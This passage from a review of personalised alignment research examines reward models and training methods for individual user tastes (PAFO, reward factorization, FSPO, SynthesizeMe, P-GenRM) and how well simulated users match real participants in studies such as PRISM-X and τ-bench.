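The comparison with ImageNet is weakened by the fact that PersonalLLM's labels come from a formula rather than from describing something real, such as the contents of a photograph. Progress on PersonalLLM carries over to people only if the methods that work best for weighted reward models also work best for human tastes. Zollo and colleagues list the realism of the simulated users as a limitation and hope that others will build more realistic ones.

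There is a direct way to check. Researchers could have the ten reward models score the answers that a PRISM participant compared, and find the weights that best explain some of that person's choices by minimising

$$-\sum_k \log \sigma\left(\sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b\big(RM_b(x_k,y_k^+) - RM_b(x_k,y_k^-)\big)\right)$$

They could then test whether these weights predict the rest. If the weights predicted no better than equal weights, either PersonalLLM could not represent the person's tastes or there would be too little data to tell. Too little data is a serious possibility, since the median participant has only 19 comparisons.

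### Users with rare tastes

Formula users are well suited to experiments in which researchers must know exactly how common each taste is. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) used them in *PAFO* to study whether personalised reward models work equally well for everyone. They drew 100 users from PersonalLLM, each with 20 preference pairs for training and 20 for testing.

For each user $u$, they calculated a support rate, the average share of other users who agree with that user's choices:

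$$\text{Supp}(u) = \frac{1}{N_u\,(|U|-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N_u} \sum_{v \neq u} A_v^{(u,i)}$$

Here $N_u$ is the number of $u$'s pairs, $|U|$ is the number of users, and $A_v^{(u,i)}$ is 1 if user $v$ ranks the two answers in pair $i$ as $u$ does, and 0 otherwise. The 15 users with the lowest support rates form the minority. The table shows how often different reward models picked the answer the user preferred.

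| Method | All users | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 83.2% | 56.7% | 87.9% |
| Group preference optimization | 80.6% | 34.0% | 88.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 81.3% | 50.3% | 86.7% |
| P-RLHF | 86.5% | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| P-RLHF with more weight on minority users | 87.6% | 73.3% | 90.1% |
| PAFO | 88.7% | 75.0% | 91.1% |

Giving a model information about the user doesn't guarantee that it learns unusual tastes. The pooled model, which ignores the user, predictably did poorly for the minority, but two of the personalised methods did even worse, including the variational method by Poddar and colleagues. P-RLHF, by Li, Zhou and colleagues, did much better but still left a gap of 19 percentage points.

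PAFO is designed to close the gap in three stages. It first trains a personalised reward model on all users, then trains a copy further on minority users alone. Finally, it trains a third model to reproduce the first model's outputs for majority users and the specialised copy's outputs for minority users. This final model can be used without labelling users by group.

The specialised copy reached 86.7% for minority users, close to what other models achieve for the majority, but fell to 74.5% for majority users. So the other methods fail on the minority because common tastes dominate their training, not because the minority's tastes are harder to learn.

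PAFO's advantage over giving minority users more weight is small. Minority users made 300 test choices, so the difference between 73.3% and 75.0% is five choices.

The simulated minority is also probably more uniform than a real one. Zhao and colleagues drew the weights at $\alpha = 0.001$, so nearly every user copies just one reward model. With about ten users per model, the 15 minority users probably each copy one of only one or two models that rank answers differently from the rest. Group preference optimization predicted their preferences correctly only 34% of the time, which is below chance, so they often wanted the opposite of what the majority wanted. Real people with unusual tastes are more likely to differ from the majority in many different ways, and a single specialist might not suit them all.

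On a second dataset, whose 500 simulated users each prefer one of five writing styles, PAFO raised accuracy for the minority from 31.5% to 74.5% and kept it about the same for the majority. Each minority is again a group of users with identical tastes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check their findings with people.

A more general objection applies to all of these percentages. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) criticises researchers for evaluating reward models separately from the language models they guide, because this obscures whether users get answers they prefer. In PAFO's experiment with PersonalLLM, every test pair consists of a user's favourite and least-liked answers, which are the easiest to rank. A reward model that ranks these correctly can still choose poorly between two good answers.

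### Learning the dimensions of taste from choices

Zollo and colleagues took ten reward models that others had built and assumed that their mixtures would cover a range of tastes. Reward factorization starts from users' choices instead and looks for a small set of scoring functions that explains them. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write user $i$'s reward as

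$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_i^j\, \phi^j(x,y)$$

The formula resembles PersonalLLM's, but both the base functions $\phi^j$ and the weights $\lambda_i^j$ are learned in training. The weights can also be negative, so the first limit of PersonalLLM doesn't apply here. If one base function measures formality, one user can have a weight of 2 and another a weight of −2, so a user can dislike a quality that most people like.

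The method amounts to a test of whether a few shared dimensions fit many users. Imagine a table with a row for every user and a column for every pair of answers, where each cell holds the probability that the user prefers the first answer. After conversion to log-odds, the whole table should equal

$$\sigma^{-1}(P) = \Lambda^\top \Phi$$

where $\Lambda$ holds $J$ numbers per user and $\Phi$ holds $J$ numbers per pair. If a small $J$ predicts choices well, then a short list of numbers is enough to describe each user. The individual dimensions have no special status, because many other sets of base functions with correspondingly adjusted weights give exactly the same predictions.

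To learn a new user's weights, the system shows them pairs of answers to choose between, selecting each pair to reduce uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. With this strategy, 15 choices were as useful as more than 40 choices between randomly selected pairs.

In an experiment on PRISM users with 40 choices each, using more than six base functions improved predictions little. The limited data could be part of the reason, since each additional function adds a weight to estimate from the same 40 choices. But a separate analysis of the training data also showed a drop-off at around six.

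This result is less striking because the choices came from language models rather than people. The method needs participants to judge the same answers, but PRISM's participants hardly ever did. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had language models label the pairs on the participants' behalf, following PERSONA's procedure, until each prompt had 50 judgements. Six dimensions may be enough to describe how a language model imagines these participants but too few to describe their actual tastes.

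They also built a dataset called Attributes, in which language models play 84 types of user. It covers seven attributes, each with two opposite traits. For length, the traits are preferring detailed answers and preferring concise ones. Every user has two of these traits. After training, several of the learned dimensions resembled the attributes, including one that ran from informal to formal. So the method can recover dimensions that are present in the data, but this doesn't establish that people's tastes have such a simple structure.

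Shenfeld and colleagues compared their method with PAL, which gives each user an ideal point and scores an answer by how close it is to that point. This allows a user to prefer a compromise. A user whose ideal is 1.4 for detail and 1.4 for warmth will choose answer C from the earlier example, because A and B are both further from that ideal.

The table shows how often answers chosen with each method beat the original model's answers on the Attributes data, according to a language-model judge.

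| Choices from the new user | Reward factorization | Variational preference learning | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

PAL comes last by a wide margin, but the test favors weighted sums. Users in the Attributes data want either detailed or concise answers, never something in between, so an ideal point has no advantage. Tests on PersonalLLM also favor weighted sums, because its users are weighted sums by definition. *LoRe*, another method that learns a few shared reward functions, uses PersonalLLM as one of its three test datasets, but good results there can't confirm that people's tastes are weighted sums too.

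Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method with 28 volunteers, who each compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. They estimated each volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices, using base functions learned from the Attributes data. For the other 15 prompts, the volunteer chose between an answer from GPT-4o and a version of that answer tailored to those weights. Volunteers chose the tailored version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57.4% to 76.6%).

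This is better evidence than any simulated win rate, because the volunteers judged for themselves and the system relied only on their own choices. It suggests that dimensions learned from invented users can be somewhat useful for real ones. But the study did not compare these answers with answers tailored to another volunteer's weights, so part of the 67% could come from changes that most people would like.

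Testing the underlying assumption would require many people to judge the same pairs. Researchers could then fit the table with different values of $J$ and check how well each predicts held-out choices. Shenfeld and colleagues call such a dataset an important goal, and Community Alignment already has some of the necessary overlap.

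## Training on synthetic preferences and testing on people

Few real people have judged a model trained on simulated users. Shenfeld and colleagues had 28 volunteers do so, and Singh and colleagues ran a larger trial with FSPO. An earlier section described how FSPO labels preference pairs. FSPO is also a training method, meant to prepare a model for real users by training it on invented ones.

### Each user is a task

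FSPO stands for few-shot preference optimization, where "few-shot" means learning from a handful of examples. It is a form of meta-learning, in which a model practises on many small tasks so that it can pick up a new one quickly. Singh and colleagues treat each user as a task. A training step works as follows:

1. The program picks a user and draws a few of their labelled pairs, usually eight.
2. It puts these pairs into the prompt, followed by a new question for which the same user has also labelled two answers.
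3. It adjusts the model so that the preferred answer to the new question becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable.

When the same user comes up again, the program draws a different set of pairs. If $C_u$ is the set of example pairs from user $u$, training minimises the average loss over users and their remaining pairs:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{C_u,\,(x,y^+,y^-)}\big[\mathcal{L}_\theta(x,y^+,y^- \mid C_u)\big]$$

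The loss can be DPO's or that of a close relative called IPO, which gave slightly better results:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y^+|x,C_u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x,C_u)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x,C_u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x,C_u)}$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, so training always has some incentive to push the two answers further apart. IPO instead sets a target for $h$ and penalizes overshooting it as much as falling short by the same amount. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, which means that the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one should be $e^5$, or about 148, times what they were in the starting model.

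The important difference from pooled training is that the model is also given $C_u$, the user's earlier choices. When two users label the same pair in opposite ways, the model can fit both labels only by using these choices.

A new user labels a few pairs, the program puts them into the prompt, and the model answers without further training. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026) uses as a baseline a version of FSPO that also updates a separate model for each user on that user's remaining pairs.

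### Describing the user first

In an optional step, the model writes a description of the user from the example pairs, then answers the question using both the description and the pairs. Singh and colleagues train this step by rewarding the model for the descriptions closest in meaning to the user's true persona. This requires a true persona for every training user, which only invented users have.

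One published example is a 53-year-old travel blogger who likes spontaneous adventures, is interested in living in a van and enjoys shows with dark humour. Based on her choices, the model described her as a thoughtful, empathetic nature lover who values human connection more than technology. Singh and colleagues consider this a good match. The description fits some of her other traits, such as a liking for compassionate choices and traditional ways of learning, but leaves out the travel writing, the van and the dark humour. When she asked about volunteering, the model recommended community gardens, nature reserves and animal shelters, which would suit many people.

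### An argument from robotics

Singh and colleagues borrow an idea from robotics, domain randomization, to explain why training on invented users should help with real ones. Engineers who train a robot in simulation can't reproduce the real world exactly, so they vary properties such as friction or lighting from run to run. A robot that copes with all the variations should also cope with the real world. In FSPO, each invented user is a simulated environment, and a real person should fall somewhere within the range of invented users.

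Besides variety, Singh and colleagues require structure, meaning that each user chooses consistently and that users share some tastes. If a user's tastes were as unconnected as random picks, eight labelled pairs would not help predict that user's choice on a ninth question.

The analogy with robots is imperfect. Engineers can choose a range of friction values that certainly includes the real one, but nobody has a complete list of the ways people's tastes differ, so a real user may want something that no simulated user wanted.

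In one of FSPO's smaller tasks, which tests part of the argument, the model writes film and book reviews for users who want them concise, verbose, positive or negative. Singh and colleagues tested it on users who wanted two of these traits in a combination that was absent from training, such as concise and negative. With eight examples, the win rate against the original model was 80.4% for the familiar users and 73.6% for the new combinations. This suggests the model can combine traits it was trained on separately, though less well than it handles familiar users. The test included no users with an entirely new trait.

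### Results on invented users

The main test used Roleplay, the task with 1,500 generated personas. Singh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B and tested it on users and questions that were not in the training data. Given each user's persona, GPT-4o chose between the trained model's answer and the original model's.

| Method | Information about the user | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 50.0% |
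| Original model with examples in the prompt | Labelled pairs | 63.2% |
| Variational preference learning | Labelled pairs | 67.3% |
| Pooled training with IPO | None | 72.4% |
| FSPO | Labelled pairs | 82.6% |
| FSPO with the description step | Labelled pairs | 90.3% |
| Original model with the true persona | Full persona | 90.9% |

Training on all users' choices together, without distinguishing between users, accounts for much of the improvement. A model trained this way beat the original model 72.4% of the time, presumably because it learned what GPT-4o's personas generally like. The 10-point gap between this model and FSPO is a better measure of what personalisation adds.

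FSPO's win rate rose with the number of labelled pairs, from 65.7% with one to 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. With four pairs, it did no better than the pooled model.

The model that received the true persona had no preference training, while FSPO benefits from that training as well as from whatever it infers about the user. FSPO could therefore reach the same win rate with a much poorer description, like the travel blogger's. This weakens Singh and colleagues' claim that the closeness of 90.3% and 90.9% is a sign that the description step effectively recovers the true persona. Giving the true persona to a trained model would set a fairer upper limit.

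As with ALOE, GPT-4o shaped the training data and also judged the results, so the win rates can't show whether people would agree.

### Fifty people and eleven questions

For the human trial, Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific. Each participant labelled nine pairs of answers, which became the examples in FSPO's prompt. For each of 11 further questions, they then compared an answer from FSPO with one from a model without personalisation.

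The researchers gave both answers the same paragraph format, a similar length of about 250 words and the same number of viewpoints, so that people would not choose based on appearance. Participants preferred FSPO's answer to the original model's 68.2% of the time. They preferred it to the answer from a version fine-tuned on the dataset's varied answers 72.3% of the time. The headline figure of 70% is the average of the two.

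Fifty people each answered 11 questions, giving 550 judgements split between two comparisons. The reported p-value, about 6 in a billion, is consistent with roughly 250 judgements at a 68% win rate, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about six points either way. The real interval is somewhat wider because answers from the same person aren't independent. FSPO's lead is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

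The cause of the lead is less clear. The trial left out the pooled model, which had won 72.4% of comparisons against the original with invented users. If real people liked that model nearly as much, most of the 68.2% would come from generally better answers. The comparison with the fine-tuned model doesn't rule this out, because that model was trained to imitate the dataset's answers, not to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. Like Shenfeld and colleagues' study, the trial had no comparison with answers tailored to somebody else.

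The questions also favoured personalisation, because they asked for recommendations, such as podcasts or things to do at the weekend, where knowing a few of a person's interests helps a lot. Singh and colleagues chose the questions themselves and left out politics and values so that any bias the model reinforced would do little harm. They call the study preliminary.

The trial also didn't include a comparison with a model trained on real users' choices, so it can't show how much quality developers lose, if any, by replacing people with personas. The two kinds of data might be equally good, or a few thousand human choices might produce a better model than Roleplay's 362,000 synthetic training examples. Kirk and colleagues tested personalised fine-tuning with both human and simulated users in *PRISM-X*, which the next section covers.

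### When the simulated user writes the messages

FSPO's invented users only choose between answers. In ALOE and similar projects, the invented users also write messages, so a model can adapt to how they talk as well as to what they want. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging such a simulated user by training an assistant with it and then testing whether people like the assistant better.

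They trained the same small assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, with four different simulated users and kept everything else constant. All four were built on Qwen2.5 14B and received a goal taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models:

- **Plain role-player:** a prompt tells the model to act as a user with this goal.
- **Role-player with a real opening:** a WildChat user's first message starts the conversation, and the model writes the rest.
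- **Role-player with a persona:** the prompt adds a randomly drawn description of behaviour, such as being impatient.
- **Fine-tuned user:** the researchers trained the model to write the messages that WildChat users really wrote.

The assistant was never given the goal. After a conversation of up to five turns, two language-model judges that had the goal scored the assistant from 0 to 10, and reinforcement learning raised the score.

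In the first test, the assistants answered 1,024 requests from WildBench, a set of real conversations kept out of the WildChat release. Three other language models checked each answer against a list of requirements for that conversation. In the second test, 283 people used two assistants side by side to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. They chose the better response at each turn, for at least five turns.

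| Simulated user in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant, WildBench | Win rate against the untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player with a real opening | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-player with a persona | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned user | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training an assistant with the plain role-player brought no measurable benefit for people (the 95% confidence interval for its win rate against the untrained assistant was 46.5% to 54.9%). The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user beat the untrained one, and it beat the assistant trained with the role-player in 57.3% of comparisons.

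WildBench slightly favours the fine-tuned user simulator, because the benchmark's test conversations come from the same source as the messages the simulator learned to imitate. The human study has no such link, so its result is more convincing even though the margin is smaller.

Further tests suggest why the role-players were less useful. Suh and colleagues paired each assistant with simulated users it had not trained with and had judges score the conversations out of 100. The assistant trained with the plain role-player scored 20 points higher than the untrained one when paired with that same role-player, but only 12 points higher with the fine-tuned user. Role-players tend to be cooperative and write clear, complete messages. The fine-tuned user is often ambiguous and holds back information, as real people do, so its assistant had trained on harder conversations. That assistant scored highest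 with every simulated user, including the three role-players.

Replacing the model that role-played users from personas with the newer Qwen3, at 14 and 32 billion parameters, produced no significant gain on WildBench. Enlarging the fine-tuned user simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters, however, raised the win rate of the assistant trained with it from 68.4% to 75.0%. A stronger role-playing model may write more fluently without writing more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model can learn real users' habits in more detail.

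These findings concern general helpfulness, since none of the assistants had to learn an individual's tastes. The human study also left out the persona version, so it can't show whether detailed instructions like ALOE's would help. But ALOE's users are role-players too, and its 32.0% improvement was measured with the same role-player used in training. The assistant trained with the plain role-player also looked much better when tested this way than it did to people.

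### Predicting what a real person will choose

Both human trials measured whether people liked an assistant's answers. Another test needs no new participants because it uses choices that people have already made. A program reads some of a person's labelled pairs and predicts their choices in the rest. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, PersonalRewardBench, in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. It contains data from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, and about 720 PRISM participants.

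They kept people with at least five preference pairs, then had GPT-4o-mini judge which questions left room for personal taste, and finally kept only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly. After this filtering, the median Arena user had seven pairs and the median PRISM participant had 22. They reserved half of the people for testing.

The last step removes pairs in which one answer is plainly better, which makes the benchmark a harder test of personalisation. Language-model judges without user information are also bound to do badly, because the researchers picked the pairs on which such judges disagree. These judges are only a little more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing.

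SynthesizeMe, the method that Ryan and colleagues tested on the benchmark, works in the opposite direction from the pipelines in earlier sections. It starts from a real person's choices and writes a persona to explain them:

1. A language model reads a question and two answers, guesses which one the user preferred and explains why. The program keeps the explanation if the guess is right. It repeats this on ten random selections of the user's pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some other pairs it has set aside.
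2. The model writes a persona based on these explanations.
3. The program uses the persona to search for the user's most informative pairs, again with ten attempts.

The persona and the selected pairs then go into the prompt of a language-model judge. The first step is included because a choice usually has more than one possible explanation. Suppose a user asks about a noisy neighbour and prefers a short answer suggesting a friendly chat over a long one about bylaws. They may like short answers or dislike formal complaints. Their choice between a short and a long answer about tax could help show which explanation is right.

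With so little data, though, the check can easily approve a wrong explanation. If the program sets aside three pairs, a set of explanations that predicts no better than a coin toss has a 1 in 8 chance of getting all three right. Over ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one useless set gets a perfect score is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{10} \approx 0.74$$

The results fit this concern. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the full method raised accuracy on Arena from 56.7% to 62.0%. The selected pairs without a persona also gave 62.0%, while the persona alone gave 53.7%, worse than giving the judge no information. Personas did help with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, especially when the prompt for writing them had been tuned on the larger model.

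The personas are at least partly accurate. PRISM participants had said in a survey what they wanted from an AI model, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona from the 70B model matched the statement of the participant it described. It found a match in 56.1% of cases, compared with 46–47% when the statement came from another participant chosen at random. Demographic details did not improve the 70B judge's accuracy on PRISM, which was 53.9% with them and 54.4% without.

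### P-GenRM and the pooled baseline

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, February 2026) reports higher accuracies on the same benchmark. Its reward model writes out its reasoning before it scores an answer. It uses the user's earlier choices to infer a persona suited to the current question, turns that persona into a list of weighted criteria, and scores both answers against the list. One person can therefore get different criteria for a factual question and a casual chat.

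Training has three stages. The model first imitates example evaluations written by OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for ranking the two answers correctly, with a bonus of up to half that reward for covering the user's stated preferences. The last stage gradually adds harder pairs.

When in use, the model can write several lists of criteria for the same user and average the resulting scores. It can also add scores based on the preferences of similar users, which it finds by sorting all users' inferred preferences into 50 groups. The table gives Zhang, Lin and colleagues' results for versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

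| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, no user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Pooled reward model, no user information | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Pooled reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM with 16 lists of criteria and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The pooled reward model has no information about the individual user, but it beat every judge in the table and matched SynthesizeMe's combined version on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their own experiments, where adding personas to a pooled model changed accuracy by less than the margin of error. What Arena or PRISM users like on average predicts a user's choices better than a language model's guess about that user does.

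P-GenRM improves on the pooled model by 5.5 points on Arena and 2.1 on PRISM, or by 8.7 and 4.8 with the extra scoring. Some of this gain may not come from personalization, because P-GenRM also reasons before scoring and the pooled model doesn't. Most of the benefit from extra scoring comes from averaging, since averaging over 32 lists of criteria for the same user reached 75.6% and 67.7% without using similar users. Scores based on similar users alone were much lower, at 66.9% and 57.7%.

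Singh and colleagues also ran FSPO on PRISM and reported 82.8%, compared with 61.7% for pooled training. These numbers aren't comparable with those in the table, because Singh and colleagues didn't apply PersonalRewardBench's filters. PRISM also yields several pairs from each message, so if an example pair shared an answer with the pair to be predicted, the model could get some predictions right by recognising the answer. If both models learned from the choices recorded in PRISM, the result also isn't evidence about synthetic data.

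*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, covers questions about art, lifestyle and society. The best model on it, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in all three areas.

Even a perfect model of someone's taste would not predict every real choice, because people contradict themselves. The results of the ten-participant study would fit people picking their favourite answer 80% of the time. If the same rate held for PRISM's participants, the best possible accuracy would be around 80%, and P-GenRM's 68.1% would be about 12 points below the limit rather than 32. Finding the actual rate would require asking PRISM's participants to judge the same answers again.

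## How simulated users compare with real ones

Researchers rarely run the same experiment with both real and simulated people, so it is usually hard to tell how far to trust a simulated result. *PRISM-X* is an exception. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back, and the 530 who returned, from 52 countries, compared four models. The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in the participants' place.

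### Personalised training against pooled training

All four models come from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, mostly the 8-billion-parameter version. The first is the original model. The second has a description of the participant in its prompt, either demographic facts alone or with a summary that GPT-4o wrote from the participant's PRISM data. Kirk and colleagues trained the third with DPO on all participants' pooled PRISM choices, and the fourth with P-DPO, the personalised form of DPO used in P-RLHF.

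P-DPO learns a block of numbers $e_u$ for each user $u$, which the program places in front of the prompt as if it were ten extra tokens. The block is a weighted mix of $K$ components that all users share:

$$e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, V_k$$

Write $h_u$ for the quantity inside DPO's $\sigma$ when the model has the user's own block, and $h_0$ for the same quantity when it has a generic block. Training minimises the average of

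$$-\alpha \log\sigma(h_u) - (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(h_0)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between fitting the individual and fitting users in general.

Each participant talked about four subjects: anything they liked, something important to them, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. They typed an opening message, saw four unlabelled answers in random positions and picked a favourite. They then continued with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription.

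| Model | Favourite first answer | Rating against the original | Weekly price against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Both trained models clearly beat the original and the prompted model. Based on the estimated odds for first answers, the personalised model would win 59% of direct comparisons with the original, and the pooled model would win 57%. The personalised model would win only 53% of comparisons with the pooled model. After the full conversations, participants did not rank either of these two models first significantly more often than the other, but they rated the personalised model 1.5 points out of 100 higher, a significant difference.

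FSPO's human trial had no pooled model, so it could not separate these effects. In PRISM-X, most of the benefit comes from training on a varied group of people, and little from adapting to the individual. That may be partly because PRISM has so few comparisons per person. Kirk and colleagues point out that a pooled model can also adapt to some extent without any user information, because people with different tastes tend to ask different questions. Changes in participants' preferences are a less likely explanation, since 92% of participants agreed, when shown their own 2023 description of how an AI model should behave, that it still reflected what they wanted.

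The prompted model did worse than the original model, which had no personalisation, but it also gave the shortest answers. Its first answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the original and 355 for the trained models, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant, while the personalised model still led the original. The models tested were also fairly small and the prompts simple, and stronger models may make better use of a description.

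Training also made the models more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and participants gave higher ratings to answers with these traits. A preference dataset records what people like when they choose, which may not be what benefits them over months of use.

### The same experiment with GPT-4o as the participant

To simulate each participant, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o the person's demographics, their account of their values and their description of how an AI model should behave. They ran two main versions of the simulation. In the judging version, GPT-4o read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the models. In the full version, it wrote the user's messages in new conversations with all four models, then ranked them.

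For the group as a whole, both versions came close to the human result. The full simulation ranked the four models in the same order as people did, which a random ordering would have a 1 in 24 chance of doing. The judging version swapped the two trained models, which people had barely distinguished.

For individuals, the researchers compared each simulated ranking with the participant's own, using Kendall's $\tau$. Four models form six pairs. If $C$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ are in the opposite order, then

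$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

The coefficient $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for random rankings. Without ties, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, shown in the middle column below.

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Mean $\tau$ | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25.0% |
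| GPT-4o, full simulation | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, judging only | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

The full simulation's 32.3% is about what a program would have scored by naming the personalised model every time, without reading anything about the participant. The odds for the final rankings imply that people put that model first in about a third of trials.

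Simulated users can predict a group's preferences well while predicting individual preferences poorly. Kirk and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices favored longer, more specific and more flattering answers about as much as people's did. These shared preferences are enough to rank the models correctly on average, and errors about individuals largely cancel out over 1,855 trials. A developer may therefore be able to use simulated users to find out which of two models people prefer, but the simulation is weakest on the individual judgements that a user-specific preference dataset needs.

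### Why people's own consistency is the benchmark

The last row of the table shows how consistent each participant was. Kirk and colleagues turned a participant's ratings in each trial into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person gave in that trial. The two disagreed on about one pair in five.

This makes 0.57 a fairer target than 1, because some mismatches come from the participant's inconsistency rather than the simulator's mistakes. On a scale where random guessing is 0% and people's agreement with themselves is 100%, the judging version scores 39% ($0.22/0.57$) and the full simulation 19%.

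The benchmark isn't a strict maximum, because a simulator could agree with people more often than they agree with themselves. By the same calculation as for the ten-participant study, 79% self-agreement would fit people who state a stable preference correctly about 88% of the time. A simulator that knew those preferences would match 88% of their statements. However, participants gave their ratings and rankings within minutes of each other and could remember one while giving the other. After a week, they would probably agree with themselves less often, and their choices would also be harder to predict.

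If the judging version labeled a dataset with the same accuracy, about four in ten labels would contradict the real user's preferences. But PRISM-X is a hard test because its four models are closely related and often gave similar answers. A judge should do better on pairs with obvious differences, such as the museum visit and bar crawl in FSPO.

### Position bias

Some of GPT-4o's mistakes are unrelated to taste. The program shuffled the order of the four models in every trial, so each position should have ranked first 25% of the time.

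| Position | People | GPT-4o, judging only | GPT-4o, full simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Last | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

People mildly preferred the last position, at the right of the screen. In the full simulation, GPT-4o was six times as likely to prefer the model whose conversation came first in its prompt as the one whose conversation came last. Shuffling stops this bias from favouring any model overall, but it still affects individual rankings. FSPO's filter, which submits every pair in both orders, would remove many of these errors, but four long conversations have 24 possible orders to check.

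### Messages that people wouldn't write

A simulated user has to judge answers and behave like a person in conversation. The full simulation did worse than the version that only judged answers, partly because it had to do both. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits.

| Trait | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and easy agreement | 1.18 | 3.41 |
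| Treating the chatbot as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating facts from the profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Natural, informal writing | 7.28 | 2.27 |

GPT-4o and people also chose different topics when given the same instructions. GPT-4o favoured familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, immigration to the UK, and news from after GPT-4o's training.

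The simulated users also resembled one another far more than the participants did. The researchers measured how much the messages differed between every pair of users, then compared the distribution for people with the one for simulated users. In every subject, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was more than 0.90, so there was a level of difference that over 90% of human pairs exceeded but fewer than 10% of simulated pairs did. The contrast was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most.

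Unrealistic users change the behaviour of the models they talk to. With GPT-4o as the user, the four models gave more opinionated, specific and flattering answers than they gave people. When a real user became more flattering, the model tended to become more flattering at the next turn, but when a simulated user did, the model tended to become less so. Developers who test for flattery with simulated users could therefore miss how it builds up between models and real users.

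ALOE also uses GPT-4o to simulate users, but with a different prompt. If those users are similarly forthcoming, models trained on ALOE learn from conversations with simulated users who volunteer more about themselves than most real users would.

### 451 people and 31 simulated customers

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones might not share its faults. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from customers of an airline or a shop. A language model normally plays the customer, but Zhou and colleagues also had people play that role in the same 165 tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

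Their User-Sim Index averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four concern behaviour: writing style, how much information the customer gives at once, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. Each of these averages several measurements, such as the share of polite messages. If the simulated value is $M$ and the human value is $H$, the score for one measurement is

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H} \times 100$$

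GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and with real customers, in five bands of task difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings the two groups gave afterwards. The scores are $100(1-\text{ECE})$ and $100(1-\text{MAE})$, where $\text{ECE}$ is the average gap in success rates and $\text{MAE}$ is the average gap in ratings, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

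| Customer | Style | Information | Uncertainty | Reactions | Success | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
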